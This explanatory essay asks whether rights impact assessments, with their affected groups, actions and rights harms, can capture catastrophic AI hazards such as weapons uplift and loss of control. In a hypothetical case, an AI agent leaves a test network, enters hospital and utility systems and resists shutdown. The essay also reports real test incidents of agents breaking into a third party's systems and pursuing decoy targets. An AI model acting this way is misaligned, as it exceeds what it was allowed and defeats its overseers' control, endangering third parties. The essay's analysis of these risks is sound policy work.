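# Rights impact assessment and catastrophic AI hazards: whether affected persons and rights harms are the right units

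## What a rights impact assessment counts and what a catastrophic AI hazard is

A rights impact assessment is a structured examination of how a system may harm human or fundamental rights, done before or during the system's use. Companies have commissioned these assessments for mines, mobile networks and online platforms, and more recently for artificial intelligence products. The assessor asks whom the system affects, what it decides about them or does to them, and which of their rights may suffer. A catastrophic AI hazard is a source of possible harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Experts usually judge such harm unlikely in any one year. The two ideas come from different fields, human rights law and AI safety research, and specialists disagree about whether a rights impact assessment can describe a catastrophic hazard.

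### Where the method came from

Rights impact assessment grew out of environmental impact assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, and social impact assessment later extended this to effects on communities, such as displacement and lost livelihoods. In both, an assessor describes the project, works out what the area would look like without it, predicts the changes and proposes ways to reduce the harmful ones. Rights assessment follows the same steps but judges the effects by a different standard. An environmental or social study can weigh a gain in one place against a loss in another, but under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), the source of most corporate rights assessment, a company's good works do not offset its failure to respect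 someone's rights.

John Ruggie, a Harvard professor and the UN's special representative on the subject, developed the 31 principles over six years of research and consultation. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011, but they create no new legal obligations. They rest on three pillars: the state's duty to protect people from abuse by third parties, the company's responsibility to respect human rights, and the victim's access to remedy. A company meets its responsibility partly through "human rights due diligence", a cycle in which it assesses its impacts, acts on the findings, tracks the results and reports on them.

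The rights impact assessment is the first step in that cycle. According to the United Nations commentary, its purpose is to understand "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". The assessor studies the human rights situation before the activity begins, identifies the people it could harm, lists the rights and standards that apply, and projects how the harm could occur. Because human rights situations change, the company repeats the assessment at intervals, for instance before it launches a product or enters a new market. The company may include this work in an environmental and social assessment, as long as it still uses the full list of internationally recognised human rights as its reference point.

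Lawmakers have since carried the method into AI regulation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is mainly a product safety law, includes a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces it to the human rights impact assessment that companies already used and to the data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation examines the risks that each stage of handling personal data creates. He warns that assessing AI differs from the traditional exercise, and one of his examples of the latter concerns the Bisha mine in Eritrea. A mine has a defined site, and an assessor can go and talk to its workers and neighbours.

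For AI, the object of study varies more. According to BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide from a consultancy that carries out these assessments for technology companies, it can be a model, a single feature, a use, a country or one sale. BSR says the method is more qualitative than quantitative and does not replace technical testing. It adds that most impacts on people and society are also human rights impacts, but some relevant risks, such as those that do not concern people, may fall outside human rights.

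The first use of a rights impact assessment is to prevent harm. A company that starts early can still change a design or a contract, whereas later it can often only limit the damage. The assessment also lets the people who may be harmed participate. The company should consult them directly, in a language they understand, and turn to independent experts or human rights defenders only where direct consultation is impossible. Where harm has already happened, the company owes remedy, which can mean an apology, restitution, compensation, a penalty or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. The company uses the assessment to identify which harms need remedy and who should receive it.

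### The three units, and a welfare case

The United Nations, in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), its official guide to the principles, defines an adverse human rights impact as what occurs when an action "removes or reduces" an individual's ability to enjoy his or her human rights. That short definition contains the units in which a rights assessment counts:

- the identifiable affected group, meaning people whom the assessor can describe and could in principle consult;
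- the decision or action that touches the group;
- the rights infringement that results.

An affected person is anyone whose rights or interests a system may affect, whether or not that person uses it. Although this definition refers to an individual, in practice assessors group people in the same position and look most closely at those who are already vulnerable or marginalised.

A public agency might use a system to approve or refuse applications for welfare benefits. The affected group is the claimants and the partners and children who live on the same money. The action is the refusal, and the rights are the right to social security, in article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and the right to equal treatment, in article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Both treaties date from 1966 and bind the states that have ratified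 them, including their public agencies. The firm that sold the software has a non-binding responsibility to respect these rights under the Guiding Principles.

An invented example shows how an assessor can use the units together. Suppose 100,000 people apply in a year, of whom 80,000 are citizens and 20,000 are foreign residents. The system wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the citizens, or 800 people, and 6 per cent of the foreign residents, or 1,200 people. The assessor can find that 2,000 people, 2 per cent of applicants, have lost money they were legally entitled to, which is a matter of social security. The assessor can also find that foreign residents are a fifth of the applicants but three fifths of those wrongly refused, which raises a question of equal treatment even if nobody at the agency intended the disparity.

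The rest of the assessment is then fairly straightforward. The agency can compare error rates across groups before launch, or have an official review every refusal. Claimants' organisations can explain which questions on the form people misread. Someone the system wrongly refuses can appeal, and the agency can apologise and pay what it owes. These steps all depend on knowing who the people are, what happened to them and what they had a right to.

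### Severity and probability

Human rights practice ranks harms by severity, which has three components. Scale is how grave the harm is. Scope is how many people it affects and, in some methods, for how long. Reversibility is how far anyone can restore those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. The United Nations guide calls the limits on such restoration "irremediability", and it counts money only to the extent that money achieves that restoration. A claimant who wins her appeal in two weeks and receives back payment is close to where she started, but if her landlord has evicted her in the meantime, the payment does not give her back her home.

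An impact can be severe on one component alone. For example, a wrongful death is severe even though its scope is one person. Severity is also relative, since a company compares its impacts with one another without a fixed threshold for what counts as severe. Assessors can also consider events together. BSR describes cumulative impacts, in which individually minor harms become severe as they repeat, and gives the example of an image generator that reproduces a demeaning stereotype of women. Each image does little by itself, but repeating the stereotype across many images before a large audience may contribute to a rise in gender-based violence.

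In ordinary risk management, an analyst combines the probability of a future harm with its size, often by multiplying them, so a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths scores the same as 10 certain deaths. Probability has a smaller role in human rights practice. It helps a company decide which harms to address first when it cannot address them all at once, and even then severity comes before probability. The welfare case hardly tests this approach, because with 100,000 applications a year the agency can measure the probability of a harm by counting how often it occurs.

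### Catastrophic hazards, and two more cases

A hazard is a source of harm, such as a fault line. Most discussion of catastrophic AI hazards concerns weapons uplift and loss of control.

Weapons uplift is the extra ability an AI system gives someone to make or use a weapon, above all a biological or chemical one. The word "extra" carries most of the meaning. A model that recites what any library holds gives no uplift, however alarming the text. In principle the quantity is a difference between two probabilities:

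uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other tools alone)

Nobody can complete that experiment with a real weapon, so developers have people write plans and ask experts to grade them. In one trial for Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026), which reports on its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. The chemists with the model did markedly better, and Anthropic rates the overall uplift as moderate. But the trial was small, with ten participants, and nobody carried out the plans. Anthropic reports that the attacks they described still faced problems of physics and of scaling up that the model could not solve.

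Anthropic uses two thresholds for this hazard. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known types of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

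The pathogen case is a hypothetical example of the lower threshold. A company releases a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many tasks its developer did not choose in advance. Millions of people use it for homework, programming and letters. One user, who knows some biology but has no laboratory experience, wants to produce a pathogen that can cause an epidemic. Over several months, the model helps him plan the work and find out why his attempts fail. He eventually succeeds and releases the pathogen in a city, and travellers carry it abroad. The developer had forbidden this use. The model made no decision about any of the people who died, and almost none of them had ever dealt with the user or the company.

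Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. In the version that Anthropic assesses, people rely heavily on an AI system and give it wide access to sensitive assets, and the system then takes actions that make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. The immediate event might draw little attention, perhaps a change to some research code or bad advice to a government, but it counts as catastrophic because of the later catastrophe it makes more likely.

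The agent case is more visible. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Suppose a company sets one to probe the security of a test network. With no malicious person involved, the agent gets out of the network and enters other organisations' computers, including some at hospitals and electricity suppliers. It keeps its access to those computers when the operators try to shut it down.

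Something like the beginning of this case has already happened. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's agents compromised the systems of a third party, the AI platform Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased, unnamed model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The operators could therefore still switch their system off, whereas the agent case supposes that they cannot. OpenAI afterwards added decoy targets to the hardest tasks of the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, went after the decoys in 56 per cent of the trials, while the newer model Astra never did. This result is encouraging about Astra, but it covers only the conditions of a test that OpenAI designed after the incident.

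Both companies use hazard-first assessments, which start from a dangerous capability and a route to disaster rather than from the people who might suffer. Anthropic's staff test several versions of a model against written thresholds, add evidence from trials and outside experts, and send the results to a designated officer, who decides what they mean for the overall risk.

### Why the hazards get attention now

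The developers' own documents from 2026 give the reasons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but calls this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In an exercise on a harmless stand-in, the defence of rice against an engineered crop disease, two of three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. Every team used the model, so the exercise suggests that Mythos 5 can make up for missing specialist knowledge but cannot show how the teams would have done without it. Anthropic still rates the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model. It gives the general public only Fable 5, the same model with blocks on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's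 *System Card* (2026) keeps this two-tier arrangement for the successor models in September. By then, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had linked the Hugging Face break-in with early results on Astra as signs of growing risk. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. At that level a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI names two pathways to severe harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, which are similar in structure to the pathogen and agent cases. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over these findings. The delay was expensive, which suggests that the warnings were not just advertising, though a company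 may profit from a reputation for powerful models.

### The positions

Critics of rights assessment hold that its three units do not fit catastrophic AI hazards and that assessment must start from the hazard instead. Others reply that human rights law already covers catastrophe and that assessors have read it too narrowly. A middle position keeps the rights framework and adds categories for harm to society as a whole. The Council of Europe does this in HUDERIA, its non-binding method for assessing AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A fourth group would keep rights assessment and hazard assessment separate and not expect either to cover what the other does.

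## The case that the units do not fit

In the welfare case, an assessor can identify the affected group, the action and the infringed right fairly easily. Critics argue that in the pathogen and agent cases, these are either missing or identifiable only too late to be useful. Their argument is stronger for some of these units than for others.

### No group and no decision

When the company in the pathogen case releases its model, an assessor cannot pick out the people who will later die in the epidemic, because they share no identifying trait. They are not the company's applicants, employees or neighbours, and many live in countries where it does no business. The hazard exposes everyone, so the assessor can write down "the whole population", but that does not help her decide whom to interview or whose situation to study. This is true whatever legal and ethical tests may imply about who counts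 as a victim.

The decision is no easier to find, because the model makes no decision about the people who die. It only answers a user's questions, and the harm depends on what the user chooses to do with the answers, which in the worst cases is a crime. Some of the same answers might help many students who never hurt anyone, so the assessor cannot reliably identify the harmful output by reading outputs one at a time.

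A rights assessment can cover harm done through a third party. The UN Guiding Principles cover harm that a company causes, harm to which it contributes, and harm linked to its products through its business relationships. The UN's official guide gives the example of a company that hands data about internet users to a government, which uses it to prosecute dissidents. There, the company knows who receives the data, and an assessor can describe the dissidents beforehand. The developer in the pathogen case does not know which of its millions of users is dangerous, and it has forbidden what that user does. European data protection law raises a similar difficulty. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, read that law as requiring a sufficient link between an organisation's handling of personal data and the bad consequence. It is hard to say whether any such link would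 still be sufficient after months of deliberate work by a stranger.

The agent case is different because the system acts on its victims when it enters a hospital's computers, but nobody decided that it should enter them. The operators decided to run a security test on a closed network, and an assessor examining that decision would have looked at the network and the few people who work on it.

A defender of the units can reply that the critics are looking at the wrong decision, and that an assessor could instead examine the developer's decision about whether to release a model, to whom and with which restrictions. Anthropic's choice to release Fable 5 to the public and hold back Mythos 5 is an example. This is a good reply, but the affected group is still hard to define, because a decision to release a model with dangerous abilities affects everybody.

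### The fields of Article 27

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act is an actual legal form against which to check the argument. Article 27 requires it from certain deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk AI system, not from the providers that develop one. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 27*, these deployers are mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, along with firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The requirement would cover the welfare agency but not the developer in the pathogen case, so applying the form to that developer is a thought experiment.

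The duty does not yet bind anyone. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, gave August 2026 as the starting date. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported.

The article lists six fields, and the developer could write something in most of them.

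| Field | Pathogen case | Agent case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | Filled: homework, programming, letters. The weapon project is outside the intended purpose | Filled: a security test on a closed network |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | Filled: continuous, by millions of people | Filled: the dates of the test |
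| (c) Categories of persons and groups that the use is likely to affect in the specific context | Filled for users. Blank, or "everyone", for the victims | Filled for staff on the test network. Blank for hospitals, electricity suppliers and the people who depend on them |
| (d) Specific risks of harm to the groups in (c) | Filled for wrong answers. Blank for the epidemic | Filled for damage to the test network. Blank for break-ins elsewhere |
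| (e) Human oversight, according to the instructions for use | Filled: staff monitor accounts | Filled: operators watch the agent and can shut it down |
| (f) Measures if those risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Filled for users' complaints. Blank for the epidemic | Filled for the test network. Blank for other organisations |

The answers in (a) and (b) would be true but would contain nothing about the hazard. In (c), the words "likely" and "specific context" discourage any mention of an improbable epidemic that could start anywhere. That omission carries over to (d), which covers only harm to the groups in (c), and to (f), which covers only the risks in (d). In the agent case, the developer would list the shutdown procedure as a safeguard in (e), even though the failure of that procedure is part of the hazard. A developer could therefore give an honest answer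 in every field without mentioning either catastrophe. This is worse than leaving a field blank, because a regulator who reads the form has no reason to ask for more.

The scope of Article 27 also has gaps. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, point out that the duty does not cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One failure there could harm many people at once. Removing the exemption would not help in the agent case, however, because the electricity supplier in that case is the victim of somebody else's agent. Lasek-Markey and Hogan also note that the Act sets no explicit penalty for a deployer who ignores Article 27.

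EU lawmakers also addressed these hazards elsewhere in the Act. Developers of general-purpose models answer to the European Commission's AI Office under Articles 53 and 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about model safety, security and independent external evaluation. The Act also defines a kind of risk specific to the most capable of these models. The definition, which Kloza and colleagues quote, lists fundamental rights with public health, public security and society as a whole, and does not require anyone to name a group. Some of the blanks in the table therefore exist because the Act deals with these hazards in other provisions.

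### From a breach to a risk

A person or an organisation normally infringes a right only when they do something, or fail to do something they owed to someone. A hazard exists earlier. In the pathogen case, it exists from the day the company puts the model on sale, even though it might never have led to anything. Kloza and colleagues use "risk" for a consequence that may still happen and "infringement" for one that already has. The AI Act refers to risks to fundamental rights, so assessors are expected to consider infringements that have not yet happened. d.pia.lab, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objected in its *EC consultation on High Risk AI* (2025) that the notion of such risks "remains unclear".

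Lawyers had met the problem before, when the EU was preparing its General Data Protection Regulation. The draft required an assessment where the use of personal data posed risks to people's "rights and freedoms". In a conference paper, Gellert, Rommetveit and van Dijk (2014) distinguished several relations between risks and rights: "risks or rights, rights as risks, risks within rights". On a natural reading, the first means that a regulator either manages a risk or enforces a right, the second that an analyst estimates the probability of an infringement like that of any other bad outcome, and the third that a court keeps the legal test and considers the risk as one of the facts.

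Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit (2016) warned in *A risk to a right?* that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict. They thought the new assessments, in their current form, might even endanger the rights to privacy and data protection.

The welfare case illustrates how this could happen. An agency that wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants may regard that as a low error rate, whereas a court would decide whether the agency owed one particular claimant the money. If officials come to think of her right as a quantity with a tolerable level of loss, she is worse off than before anyone assessed the risk. With a catastrophic hazard, the confusion can also run the other way. If an assessor counts a risk only when she can identify a person with a claim and an act that would breach it, she may leave out a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an epidemic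 because nobody has a claim yet. Van Dijk and his co-authors did not conclude that the merger must fail. They suggested learning from environmental governance and the courts, which relate risks to rights in other ways.

Some lawyers would assess rights violations without considering harm at all. *Hildebrandt stresses the need to steer free from harm-approach*, from the computational law research project COHUBICOL, summarises a speech in which Professor Hildebrandt said that the EU's Court of Justice can establish a violation without proof of harm. She wanted rights assessments to follow the court. This would take them further from hazard-first assessments, which focus on harm on a vast scale. But if a violation does not require harm, a developer could in principle violate a right on the day it releases a system, before anyone has died.

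The philosopher Reeves (2015) argues in *Standard Threats* that human rights largely protect people against others imposing risks on their interests, not against harm as such. On that view, a company that exposes the public to an unjustified chance of an epidemic wrongs even those who never fall ill, and the critics are mistaken to think that the hazard must occur before a right is breached. His argument concerns the nature of duties and does not establish what a court would hold. Anyone who adopts it must also work out which risks are unjustified, since every driver imposes a small risk on strangers.

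### A logical bridge

In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) try to connect risks and rights without waiting for a breach. They list the features of a deployment scenario, meaning one way of using a system. They then judge whether the scenario "promotes" a right, by supporting its realisation, or "demotes" it, by preventing that. In one example, a university uses AI to allocate scholarships. If the university selects students by low income and does not ask them to consent to the use of AI, the scenario promotes social assistance and demotes privacy.

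Next, the assessor ranks the rights in each scenario. A right in position x in a ranking of y rights has the weight y/x, so the first of two rights has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. The score for the whole system is

impact = (weights of the rights adopted) − (weights of the rights demoted)

where a right counts as adopted if the assessor gives effect to it in that scenario. If the scenario demotes the first right in the ranking, the assessor turns to the next one. For a general-purpose model, she lists whole families of scenarios and adds up their scores.

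This removes one of the critics' objections, because a scenario can demote the right to life before anyone acts. Suppose the assessor in the pathogen case lists the weapon project as a scenario and ranks the right to life first and freedom of information second. The scenario demotes the right to life, which subtracts 2, and the assessor then adopts freedom of information, which adds 1, for a score of −1. Ferrigno and colleagues define the least risky design as the set of scenarios with the highest score, so the developer should leave this scenario out.

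But the developer in the pathogen case had already excluded that use by forbidding it, and the user went ahead. The method helps a designer choose among uses but doesn't measure how well a prohibition holds. The worked examples are all uses that somebody wants, from booking patients' appointments to drafting laws. The final score also leaves out likelihood, although the same chapter includes it in an informal account of risk. The bridge is a real advance for rights that a planned use would damage, but it does much less for a use that nobody planned, which is what both catastrophic cases involve.

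### Consultation and remedy

Consultation and remedy both assume that a company can find the affected people beforehand and that they survive to make a claim. A recital of the AI Act, as reproduced by the unofficial source Springlex (2024), refers to involving representatives of the groups that a system is likely to affect, independent experts and civil society organisations. CECU considers the procedural safeguards in Article 27 minimal. Even generous safeguards would be of limited use in the pathogen case, because no organisation represents the people an epidemic would kill, and a complaints office could not help them afterwards. Their heirs might sue, but if compensation were 1 million euros per death (an invented figure), 10 million deaths would cost 10 trillion euros, which no developer could pay. After a lasting loss of control, there might be no court able to enforce an order.

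This part of the argument is strong for extinction and weaker for less deadly catastrophes. An epidemic that killed one person in a hundred would leave ninety-nine who could give evidence and claim for their own losses. Before a model's release, the assessor can also consult epidemiologists and hospital managers in place of the people she cannot reach. But consultation is also meant to uncover what the company does not know. Benefit claimants can often provide this information from their own experience of the system. The potential victims of an epidemic have no such knowledge of the model, so interviewing more of them would not reveal whether it can help someone make a weapon.

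### Whether the units or the forms are at fault

One way to find out is to rewrite the form and keep the units. Suppose the developer has to complete it, the questions cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, and the developer may name the whole population as the affected group even when the harm is unlikely. Article 9 of the same Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the pathogen case, the developer could then enter the release of the model as the action, everyone as the group and the right to life as the right. In the agent case, the developer could enter the decision to run the agent, the people who depend on other organisations' computers, and the rights that would be threatened if a hospital or power supply failed.

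Ferrigno and colleagues also offer terms for such a form, adapted from climate research. The assessor describes the hazard, exposure (what the hazard might reach), vulnerability (what makes people or things susceptible to it), and response (what reduces the risk). A rights assessment that uses these terms can start from a dangerous capability and still consider who would suffer most, such as people in crowded housing with no hospital nearby.

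For now, practical guidance mostly follows the existing form. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for deployers, especially public authorities. The AI Office must also produce a questionnaire for deployers, which could include a question about misuse. The office had not issued the questionnaire when Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché la Fria diventa centrale per i diritti fondamentali* described the law.

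A better form would remove the blanks, so the critics are wrong to blame the units for them. But the units are a poor guide to finding a catastrophic hazard, even though they can record one that somebody has already found. The developer could make the same entries for a model that gives real help with a weapon and for one that only recites a textbook. It could also make the same entries for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, although only GPT-5.6 Sol targeted OpenAI's decoys. OpenAI learned of that difference from a capability test, and none of the three units would have prompted an assessor to run one.

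If a rights impact assessment does not prompt developers to look for a catastrophic hazard, the omission could also matter legally. Kloza and colleagues argue that data protection law requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify risks, and does not hold them liable merely because an assessment missed something. If authorities interpret a duty to assess AI the same way, a developer could miss the hazard and still have complied, unless reasonable efforts included testing for it.

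Rights are still relevant to catastrophe. An engineered epidemic takes people's lives, just as an unlawful shooting does. Whether human rights law already obliges anyone to prevent those deaths depends on the law's content, not on whether an assessment form is badly worded.

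## The case that human rights law already covers catastrophe

Defenders of human rights law argue that catastrophic AI hazards don't need a new category. They hold that mass death is the gravest violation of the right to life, and that states already have to protect people from foreseeable threats to life. If an engineered epidemic is foreseeable, a state must act against it, even if nobody can predict who would die.

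Human rights experts reasoned this way about nuclear weapons long before they considered AI. In *CCPR General Comment No. 14* (1984), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, counted the design, testing, manufacture and possession of nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life. It included the danger that someone might use such a weapon by mistake. The Committee was therefore already applying the right to life to a future disaster that had no identifiable victims and might begin by accident.

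### What a state has to do

The right to life requires a state not to kill people arbitrarily (the negative duty) and to protect them from other dangers, including other people (the positive duty). The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019), which replaced the 1984 comment, covers both. A general comment is the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant. Courts take it seriously, but it does not bind states as the treaty itself does.

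The Committee rejects a narrow reading of the right to life. A state must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private people and companies, and it can breach this duty even if nobody dies. This answers one of the critics' objections, because a state in the pathogen case could be in breach before anyone releases a pathogen. But the Committee limits the duty to measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the state.

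Some passages by the UN Human Rights Committee come close to the two hypothetical cases. The Committee wants states to reduce the spread of potentially lethal weapons to unauthorised individuals. That passage is about private armies and vigilantes, and the Committee probably had guns in mind, but an engineered pathogen is a lethal weapon too. The Committee also wants states to plan for man-made disasters, such as a massive cyberattack that disrupts essential services, which is roughly what the agent could do to hospitals and electricity suppliers. A state must also control what companies do on its territory if the effect on lives abroad is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The effect in the pathogen case might not count as direct, because a stranger's crime comes between the company and the deaths.

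None of these passages requires anyone to name a victim. The Committee does require a personal risk in deportation cases, where general danger in the destination country is enough only in the most extreme circumstances, but it uses a general test when it considers how a state should protect the public. A rights assessor who always looks for an identifiable group is applying something like the deportation test where the general one would be enough.

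The comment also deals with weapons of mass destruction. *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons* (2021), published by the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, reports that the UN Human Rights Committee finds the threat or use of nuclear weapons incompatible with respect for the right to life. InDepthNews reports that a footnote also refers to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. In the Committee's drafting record, one member says that the paragraph clearly covered weapons other than nuclear ones. The chair reminded members that the comment was about the right to life and that its drafters could not deal with every related subject. The paragraph mainly concerns what states do with such weapons, so the sentence about unauthorised individuals is more useful for the pathogen case.

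### The argument from precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply this law to AI. They are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and they argue that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but the risk is not zero.
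2. Precaution is a general principle of international law. Where harm could be serious or irreversible, a state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait.
3. The right to life places positive duties on states, and these extend to grave threats whose likelihood nobody can establish.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

For the first step, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible without knowing how likely they are, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They place extinction by AI in the last group.

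It is easy to accept that the risk is not zero, but that is true of almost any activity, so it cannot be enough to create a duty. The authorities Druzin and colleagues rely on require more. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, considering deep seabed mining, required states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks". The argument would be better if it started from the premise that plausible evidence of the risk exists, which is a stronger claim that sceptics can dispute on the facts.

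The second step comes from environmental law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Treaties and other agreements on the climate, the oceans, biodiversity, chemicals and food safety contain similar language. The same chamber of the Tribunal saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Druzin and colleagues add that precaution was always meant to protect people as well as nature, because the Rio Declaration puts human beings at its centre. Their point is a good reason to extend the principle to AI, but it does not show that states have already done so.

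Several authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite in their footnotes cast doubt on whether the precautionary principle applies generally. In a 1998 dispute over beef hormones, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that the principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel on genetically modified products found in 2006 that the debate over the principle's general status was still open. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues have better support for precaution in environmental and health regulation than for a principle that covers every dangerous technology.

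Lawyers also disagree about what precaution requires. On the weak reading, it only permits a state to act. This would help a government defend AI restrictions against a trade law complaint, but a government that preferred to do nothing could ignore it. On the strong reading, a state must act. On an even stronger one, anyone who wants to carry out a risky activity must first prove that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues find it logical to place this burden on AI developers, but they accept that the idea lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills.

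The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that rules against existential risk would delay certain benefits for the sake of a speculative danger, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, who makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, provided only that regulators choose the cheapest measures that work. This is a fair answer to critics who rely on Sunstein, but it does less to address McGinnis's doubt about whether the risk exists. Still, waiting for better knowledge is sensible only if warning signs would appear in time to act.

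The argument may not need a general principle, because human rights bodies have made precaution part of the right to life. Druzin and colleagues point out that General Comment 36 endorses a precautionary approach to environmental harm, and that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights expects the same of states when serious and irreversible environmental damage might endanger life. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, said that states cannot leave intervention to the last minute and have to deal with causes. These statements are mostly about the environment, so Druzin and colleagues rely on court decisions about other dangers to extend them to AI.

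### From a single target to a polluted region

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the member states of the Council of Europe, has used a narrow test for threats to particular people. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a family complained that the police had not stopped a teacher who was fixated on one of the sons and shot the boy's father dead. The Court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the lives of particular individuals. In the pathogen case, nobody could identify such individuals beforehand, and the police may never have heard of the user. Druzin and colleagues recognise that this test would exclude most uncertain dangers, and turn to cases about hazardous activities and disasters.

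The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life in two cases recounted by Heri (2025) in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) followed a deadly methane explosion at a rubbish tip. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the authorities had failed to carry out land-planning and emergency relief policies before a fatal mudslide. A mudslide has no human attacker, so the duty to protect life does not depend on one, which supports applying it to an AI system out of control. The Court has also confirmed that the right covers people who survive a clear risk to their lives, relying partly on *Kolyadenko v. Russia* (2012), which concerned a reservoir in a region prone to heavy rain and typhoons.

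The Court has developed a duty to regulate from such cases. The state must have rules on how dangerous activities are licensed, started, operated and secured, and it must supervise them. It must also require those involved to take practical measures to protect anyone whose life the activity may endanger. Druzin and colleagues want something very similar for AI. But a court would first have to decide that releasing a general-purpose model is a dangerous activity, like operating a waste site or conducting nuclear tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 without safeguards might qualify, but a model that mostly helps with homework and blocks dangerous questions about biology would be harder to include.

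The most useful precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). It concerns the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires), an area of 90 municipalities around Naples and Caserta with about 2.9 million inhabitants. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals illegally dumped, buried and burned waste there, some of it hazardous. In 1996, an Italian parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates and noted that the authorities had known of the dumping since at least 1988.

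Italy argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the waste and any particular applicant's illness. Heri notes that earlier applicants had repeatedly lost on causation, but this time the Court required only a "real and imminent" risk. A real risk is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and an imminent one is close in place and time. The Court accepted that the applicants faced such a risk because they had long lived in municipalities that the state itself had listed as polluted.

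The Court then took a precautionary approach. The state had a duty to protect a particular applicant even if it was uncertain how the pollution had affected her, because that duty included finding out how serious the risk was. Otherwise a state could fail to investigate and then use its own ignorance to deny the duty.

Much of this reasoning applies to the pathogen case. Like the user who makes the pathogen, the polluters were private actors who broke the law, and their crimes did not excuse the state. A government that knew about the danger in general terms but never had anyone test AI models could not easily plead ignorance of what they can do, and Anthropic's published findings on Mythos 5 make that plea even harder.

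### Known dangers and disputed ones

But the uncertainty in the Italian case was limited. Italy appeared to dispute only whether dioxins and heavy metals had caused a particular person's disease, not whether they endanger health. The Court relied on the fact that the authorities had long known of the general risk, so its judgment does not establish what a state owes when the general risk is disputed. Druzin and colleagues themselves say that scientists disagree about whether the threat of extinction by AI exists.

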